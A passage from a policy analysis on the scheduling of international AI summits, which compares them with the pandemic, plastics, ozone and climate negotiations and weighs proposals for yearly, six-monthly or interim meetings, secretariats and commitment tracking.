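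The deadlines had a mixed effect. Governments probably finished the main text in 2025 partly because they didn't want to go home with nothing for a second year, though the American decision to leave the WHO that January may also have united the rest. They left the exchange of data for vaccines to an annex. This was a sensible way to protect what they had agreed, but countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, so the agreement still has no legal force eighteen months after its adoption. By contrast, governments could join the Vienna Convention on ozone before agreeing on CFC limits.

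The new date hasn't created much urgency either. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that several delegations agreed in September 2026 that, given the stakes, there was no reason to rush. They had already seen two deadlines pass without penalty. They may be right, since a vague annex could fail in the first weeks of a pandemic, when there would be no time to repair it.

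### The plastics treaty

In March 2022, the UN Environment Assembly, where governments set environmental policy, asked for a legally binding treaty on plastic pollution, with the aim of finishing it by the end of 2024. Negotiators met in Uruguay that November and then in Paris, Nairobi, Ottawa and the South Korean city of Busan, according to EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*. These five sessions were roughly six months apart, about the same interval as between the first AI summits.

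The Busan session was supposed to be the last, but it ended without a plastics treaty. Another session in Geneva in August 2025 also failed to produce one, and the chair resigned soon afterwards. Governments met for one day in February 2026 to elect his successor, Julio Cordano, and have held only informal talks since. Formal negotiations will resume in Nairobi in March 2027, nineteen months after the Geneva session and more than two years after the deadline.

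The main dispute has hardly changed. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth in plastic production, and the EU won't accept one that deals only with waste. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on production. The Associated Press reported on 5 December 2026, in KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, that Cordano has written a guide for the negotiators with possible wording for each article. The guide includes optional wording that would exclude production from the treaty. Environmental groups called this a gift to industry. Cordano replied that he needs a text everyone can accept.

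Unlike the deadline for the pandemic agreement, this one didn't bring governments much closer together, and it hasn't led them to postpone the hardest issue to an annex. An annex would be difficult because governments disagree about what the treaty is for. In the pandemic talks, rich and poor countries both want pathogen data to flow in an emergency and disagree about what should be given in return. Oil producers gain nothing from a production limit, so they may prefer no treaty to a strong one, and delay benefits them.

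The wording on scope could matter more than anything else agreed in March. If the treaty covers production but sets no limits yet, members could add limits later and tighten them, much as they did for CFCs. If it excludes production, members would have to amend the treaty before later meetings could limit production, and opponents could decline to join the amendment. Supporters of a strong treaty could therefore accept weak limits more safely than a narrow scope.

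Cordano has said that governments shouldn't rush and that the treaty must be effective (The New Indian Express, *Plastic production, chemicals remain on negotiating table, says INC Chair*, 2026). He also thinks a deal in March is possible (CNA, *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March*, 2026). The talks have included both five sessions at short intervals and a long pause, so the spacing of the meetings seems unlikely to be what is holding the treaty back.

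### Making, reviewing and tightening rules

| Job | Cases | Schedule that has worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Making a rule | Montreal 1987, Paris 2015; Copenhagen, pandemics and plastics for contrast | Repeated working sessions before one final date, with the hardest question settled or set aside in time |
| Reviewing conduct | Climate conferences, global stocktake | Regular reporting, with a full review every few years |
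| Tightening a rule | Ozone adjustments | Expert assessments at least every four years, and a yearly meeting that can act on them |

The number of meetings has been a poor predictor of whether talks produce rules. Negotiators met often before Copenhagen and for the plastics treaty, but both deadlines passed without the intended agreement. The successful talks took between two and a half and four years. A deadline seems to help governments finish a deal they already want, but governments that prefer no deal can let the deadline pass.

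Reviews can be further apart, because conduct changes slowly and governments need time to collect data. But five years is a long time to leave a country off track, and the climate process can do little to correct it between reviews. Governments could publish yearly reports to cover the years between, without negotiating a yearly declaration.

Governments have needed regular chances to tighten treaty limits, but they have not needed to use every one. Members of the Montreal Protocol have met every year since 1989, but they adjusted its phase-out schedules in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997 and 1999, and then not until 2007. In the other years they could deal with routine business, and nobody regarded these meetings as failures. Hosts of climate conferences have found it much harder to hold a routine meeting without it being seen as a failure, perhaps because presidents and prime ministers now attend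 so often.

The AI summits have so far concentrated on producing new texts. No summit has formally reviewed how well governments kept the promises made at an earlier one, and none has tightened an existing limit, because the declarations don't set any limits. If governments agreed on risk thresholds for frontier AI, they could adopt the ozone procedure, in which experts propose changes and officials adopt them without a new declaration. However, the protocol allows four years between assessments, which would be too long for AI. At the rates of progress implied by the International AI Safety Report, the length of task that AI can complete would double six to eleven times in that period.

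## What practitioners and researchers recommend for the calendar

The week before Bletchley opened, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said her government might set up the summit "every year or every six months", according to City AM's *AI summit could happen twice a year*. Proposals for the calendar have mostly stayed within that range since. Their proponents have often organised the summits, advised governments about them or attended them, so they know the summits well but also have a stake in them.

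### Three options in the Oxford memo

The most detailed proposals are in the January 2025 memo by Velasco and colleagues. Its 30 authors include Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's preparations for Bletchley and helped lead its negotiations for Seoul, and Lucia Velasco, who had worked in the Spanish government for over ten years. Organisers of earlier summits attended a workshop for the memo, but the text doesn't separate their views from the authors'.

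Some of the authors also had a stake in the result. Two worked for Google DeepMind, and the memo recommends bringing leading AI companies into the summits' core group. Yoshua Bengio chairs the safety report that the proposed interim meetings would discuss. According to a notice at the front, the authors don't necessarily agree with every recommendation.

They compare three schedules.

| Option | Meetings in two years | Reasons for | Reasons against |
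|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly summits with continuing contact | 2 summits, working groups and perhaps 8 online meetings | Predictable; time for work between summits; lighter burden on organisers | May be too slow for sudden developments; relies on countries staying active between summits |
| Flexible six-monthly summits | About 4 summits | More high-level contact; hosts can move the date to suit events | Uncertainty if dates keep moving; heavy burden on hosts and participants |
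| Yearly summits with an interim meeting | 2 summits and 2 smaller meetings | Combines political attention with technical work; keeps a core group engaged | Risk of creating two classes of participant; needs entry criteria; more to plan |

The authors recommend the third option, in which leaders would make decisions and announcements once a year. Between summits, ministers and experts from the core group would check progress on earlier promises, discuss new scientific findings and prepare material for the next summit. They think this schedule would keep up with AI and still leave enough time for preparation and follow-up.

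They describe this as keeping the yearly format, but they also say the current practice is to hold a summit every six months. In effect, they propose that leaders meet less often than originally intended.

The best argument for an interim meeting is probably that it would help governments prepare. They seem to have negotiated the Paris and New Delhi declarations in a few weeks, and a meeting six months before a summit would give them a date for discussing a first draft. G7 and G20 scores were also higher on subjects that ministers had met about, which offers some support, though the meetings may not have been the cause. The memo has no evidence that one in-person meeting achieves more than the quarterly online meetings in the first option.

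### The case for every six months

De Zoete soon argued for a faster schedule than the one in the memo he had co-written. AIGI (2025), the Oxford initiative behind the memo, published his reaction to the Paris summit in its spring newsletter. "We can't wait 12 months," he wrote, because companies now released new models every quarter instead of every year. He wanted summits every six months, even if they were smaller or partly virtual, as in Seoul.

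At that rate, governments would face about two rounds of new models between summits if they met every six months, and four if they met yearly. They will face five between New Delhi and Geneva. De Zoete is right that AI is changing quickly, but that doesn't mean leaders need to meet more often. They don't test models themselves, and researchers can update the evidence without a summit. Fast progress would be a stronger reason for frequent meetings if governments had risk thresholds to revise, as members of the Montreal Protocol did with limits on CFCs.

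He also worked in unusually favourable conditions. Britain's prime minister wanted a summit and paid for a large one, and British officials then helped organise the next. The best evidence for his view is the Seoul summit, which produced the series' most specific commitments within seven months of Bletchley. But no other interval has been close to six months, so nobody knows whether a third or fourth summit at that pace would have done as well.

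De Zoete's proposal and the memo's are fairly similar in practice. Both would bring some governments together twice a year and accept a smaller second meeting. They differ mainly on whether leaders need to attend it. Leaders and ministers issued separate texts at Seoul, and the ministers' text was more specific, so the second meeting could probably work without leaders.

### What changed in the 2026 update

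Velasco and colleagues published an update in July 2026. Ten of its 14 authors had worked on the original, but de Zoete wasn't among them. The update kept the main proposals: a separate track for frontier AI, a more durable secretariat, agendas that hosts plan together, and technical meetings between summits.

Their emphasis changed more than their recommendations. In January 2025 they wanted to keep up the momentum of a small series with no announced plans beyond its third summit. By July 2026 the series had attracted many more countries and had hosts arranged until 2028. They now worried that public engagement would grow at the expense of work on frontier AI, and wanted the next phase to focus on building lasting institutions. Their summary of the update doesn't recommend a particular interval between summits.

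By then, the gap before the next summit was longer than any of the original options allowed. A meeting halfway between New Delhi and Geneva would have fallen around 19 October 2026, four weeks after the Nordic appeal and three weeks before Macron's meeting. It would have given governments a scheduled occasion to discuss the Hugging Face break-in, though Macron's meeting showed that leaders could arrange talks themselves.

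### A slower schedule

Nobody seems to have published a case for holding AI summits every two years, although the Nuclear Security Summits kept to roughly that schedule and climate officials have debated it since 2012. This may be because people who write about AI summits tend to think AI is moving fast and governments are already behind.

In their memo, Velasco and colleagues warn that frequent meetings keep poorer countries away and say governments need enough time to carry out old promises and prepare new ones. They don't explain why a year is long enough.

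At the nuclear summits, governments used the two-year gaps to carry out their own specific pledges. Governments at the AI summits don't make such pledges, so they would have none to carry out during a two-year gap.

### Small delegations and new hosts

In May 2026, more than 65 people from civil society, research, business and government joined an online workshop about the Geneva summit, which the Swiss communications office co-hosted. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) reports that participants' most consistent request was money for travel. They also described visa refusals and asked for better remote access across time zones. Their accounts are first-hand evidence that attending is difficult, though mainly for civil society groups. The memo has no figures showing that small governments missed summits because of the schedule.

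The paper's solution would reduce the strain partly by leaving small countries out. Only a core group would attend the interim meeting, and the paper suggests 15 countries and the EU as possible members. None of the 15 is in Africa or Latin America, although Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all took part in the Bletchley summit. The paper acknowledges the risk of a two-tier system. Governments outside the core group would avoid the cost of travel, but they would see the important drafts only after others had discussed them.

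To help hosts, the proposal would have them chosen two years ahead. Hosting would rotate between regions, and core members in each region would bid. Although the proposal favors neutral venues, Switzerland couldn't have bid for 2027 under these rules because it isn't on the suggested list of core members.

Summit hosts are being announced further in advance. The Emirates was announced as a host 22 to 34 months before its summit, depending on when in 2028 it opens. Global Network Initiative reports that Japan is interested in hosting a later summit. Early notice lets a host book a venue and hire staff, but it hasn't yet led to earlier drafts.

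A secretariat could help more directly, because a new host wouldn't have to build a team from nothing. Velasco and colleagues consider three versions:

- Under light coordination, the host does most of the work with a small support group. This is cheap and flexible, but records and experience are easily lost.
- In a hybrid secretariat, a small core team stays from one summit to the next and works with the host's own staff.
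- A formal secretariat is permanent and independent of the host. It offers the most continuity, but it needs its own funding and probably difficult negotiations.

They prefer the hybrid because it would preserve some experience without a large bureaucracy, though they think sustained political will matters more than any particular design. The team's location is a sensitive question. The OECD, for example, runs a similar secretariat for another AI partnership, but China isn't an OECD member. Even the safety report's secretariat still has no permanent home. Countries would also have to give up some control.

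### Repetition without progress

*Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, which Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues wrote soon after Bletchley, pointed out that countries could keep attending summits but treat them as a formality. Meeting less often wouldn't prevent this, since governments could repeat earlier statements at yearly summits as easily as at twice-yearly ones.

Participants in the Geneva workshop proposed a public register of promises, with a named owner and timeline for each, and a review between summits. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* pledges to track past and future summit commitments. The organisation, whose partners include large AI companies, also planned regular calls from spring 2026 to prepare advice for the Swiss hosts.

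Tracking promises is cheap and doesn't need every government's consent. But there is little to track in the New Delhi Declaration, which sets no task with a future date. Participants from Asia suggested a good solution, which is to require anyone who proposes a summit session to say who will carry out any promise made there and how others will review it.

The memo recommends that three successive hosts plan together, as governments do when they hold the EU's rotating presidency. Each EU presidency lasts six months, so three governments share an 18-month programme. Three yearly AI summits would need a plan of about three years, which fits the memo's call for a "multi-year roadmap".

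The Bletchley and Seoul summits came closest to this arrangement, because Britain helped run both and the second summit's text built on the first's. Today the trio would be India, Switzerland and the Emirates. They could make the agenda more consistent without making it more demanding, since India's declaration left out severe risks and the responsible Swiss minister wants as little regulation as possible. The memo also proposes that a committee of core countries set the agenda on frontier AI, but the United States would probably sit on it, and its government rejects international schemes to govern AI.

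### A crowded calendar

In *The AI Summit Series*, Velasco argues that senior officials and company leaders can't attend every AI event and will skip a summit that offers them nothing distinctive. She wrote that before the Paris summit, and the calendar has become more crowded since. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe several meetings that all fall within 39 days.

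| Date in 2026 | Meeting | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 15–17 June | G7 summit | Évian |
| 25–26 June | Pax Silica summit, on supply chains for chips and AI | Washington |
| 6–7 July | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Geneva |
| 6–10 July | WSIS Forum, on digital development | Geneva |
| 7–10 July | AI for Good | Geneva |
| 17–20 July | World Artificial Intelligence Conference | Shanghai |
| 23 July | Digital and AI ministers of the Asia-Pacific group APEC | Shanghai |

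Ireland and Saudi Arabia also announced AI summits for later in the year, which IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* expected to be more regional. Latin American participants in the Geneva workshop called "summit proliferation" a governance problem in itself.

None of the seven summer meetings was part of the AI summit series, so holding those summits less often would have done little to ease that summer's schedule. Scheduling events together may help more. Delegates could attend three of the meetings on one trip to Geneva, but the dates overlapped, so a delegation of two couldn't follow all three. Switzerland plans to hold its 2027 summit back-to-back with AI for Good, which would also save delegates a trip.

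Velasco recommends giving the summits a clear purpose. They should concentrate on frontier AI, involve companies and civil society, and work closely with the AI safety institutes. A three-to-five-year plan and working groups that continue between summits would keep each host from starting over. A narrower agenda would also help hosts with fewer resources and leave fewer promises to track.

### Keeping leaders interested

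A clear purpose may not hold leaders' attention for long. The Nuclear Security Summits had an unusually clear subject, but leaders tired of them after six years. Velasco and colleagues credit holding AI summits every six months with sustaining high-level attention, but only two had taken place when they wrote, too few for fatigue to show.

Under their yearly schedule, leaders would have less to do, and ministers and experts would handle the work between summits. De Zoete would instead make leaders' meetings easier to attend by holding some of them online. Leaders from eight other countries joined Macron's mostly remote meeting at short notice in November 2026, which supports the idea that online meetings are practical. But they joined after a frightening incident and might not join a routine call every six months.

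More planning could also make hosting less attractive. Heads of government put effort into a summit partly because they can shape it, and Velasco and colleagues accept that standard procedures could weaken that motivation. They therefore propose letting hosts choose topics outside the frontier AI track and keep the final say over their summit's results.

### Critics who would change something else

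Some critics think the summits' powers matter more than their dates. Csernatoni (2024), a European security expert at the think tank Carnegie Europe, describes the meetings as "summit pageantry" in *The AI Governance Arms Race* and wants them to lead to binding agreements. But her own example, the Council of Europe's AI convention, shows that legal force isn't enough. The convention is binding, yet she finds that it lacks a robust system for reporting and enforcing compliance. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, also wants governments to start work on binding rules, and points out that climate negotiators needed 21 conferences to reach the Paris Agreement.

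A clear mandate can still be short. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) contrasts the summits with the UN Dialogue, which has a mandate from the General Assembly. Experts at the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more meeting. The AI summits already have hosts for the next two, despite having no mandate.

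Others focus on who attends. In *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published during the New Delhi summit, Chatham House predicted that too many participants and topics would prevent a meaningful agreement. It recommended working out solutions in smaller expert or regional meetings before bringing them to large summits. It also argued that a global agreement would be impossible without the United States and China. Both then endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which didn't mention risk, so their support isn't enough to ensure that an agreement addresses it.

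*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the opposite problem, which is that civil society groups and academics still have little meaningful part in the summits. This concern and Chatham House's have different implications for the calendar. Sixteen experienced delegations could meet online every few months, but a summit for more than a hundred countries and many outside groups needs long notice and money for travel.

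### What the proposals rest on

| Premise | Who relies on it | Support they offer |
|---|---|---|
| Regular meetings strengthen commitment | Velasco and colleagues | Results from Bletchley and Seoul, and a general reference to other forums |
| Fast model releases require six-monthly summits | De Zoete | The pace of releases, but no evidence that more summits produce better agreements |
| A secretariat keeps a series consistent | Velasco and colleagues | Examples of forums that have one, but no comparison of their results |
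| Smaller groups reach firmer agreements | Velasco and colleagues | An article from 2006 and the record of large international bodies |
| A distinct purpose keeps leaders coming | Velasco | The results of the first two summits |
| Large summits can adopt what small meetings work out | Chatham House | Examples of small meetings, but none of a summit adopting their solutions |

The premise about small groups has the most evidence from outside AI, including the landmine ban and the Copenhagen climate accord. But opponents of the ban stayed out of it, and the climate conference refused to adopt the accord. A small group could agree on strict rules for frontier AI and still struggle to get other governments to accept them.
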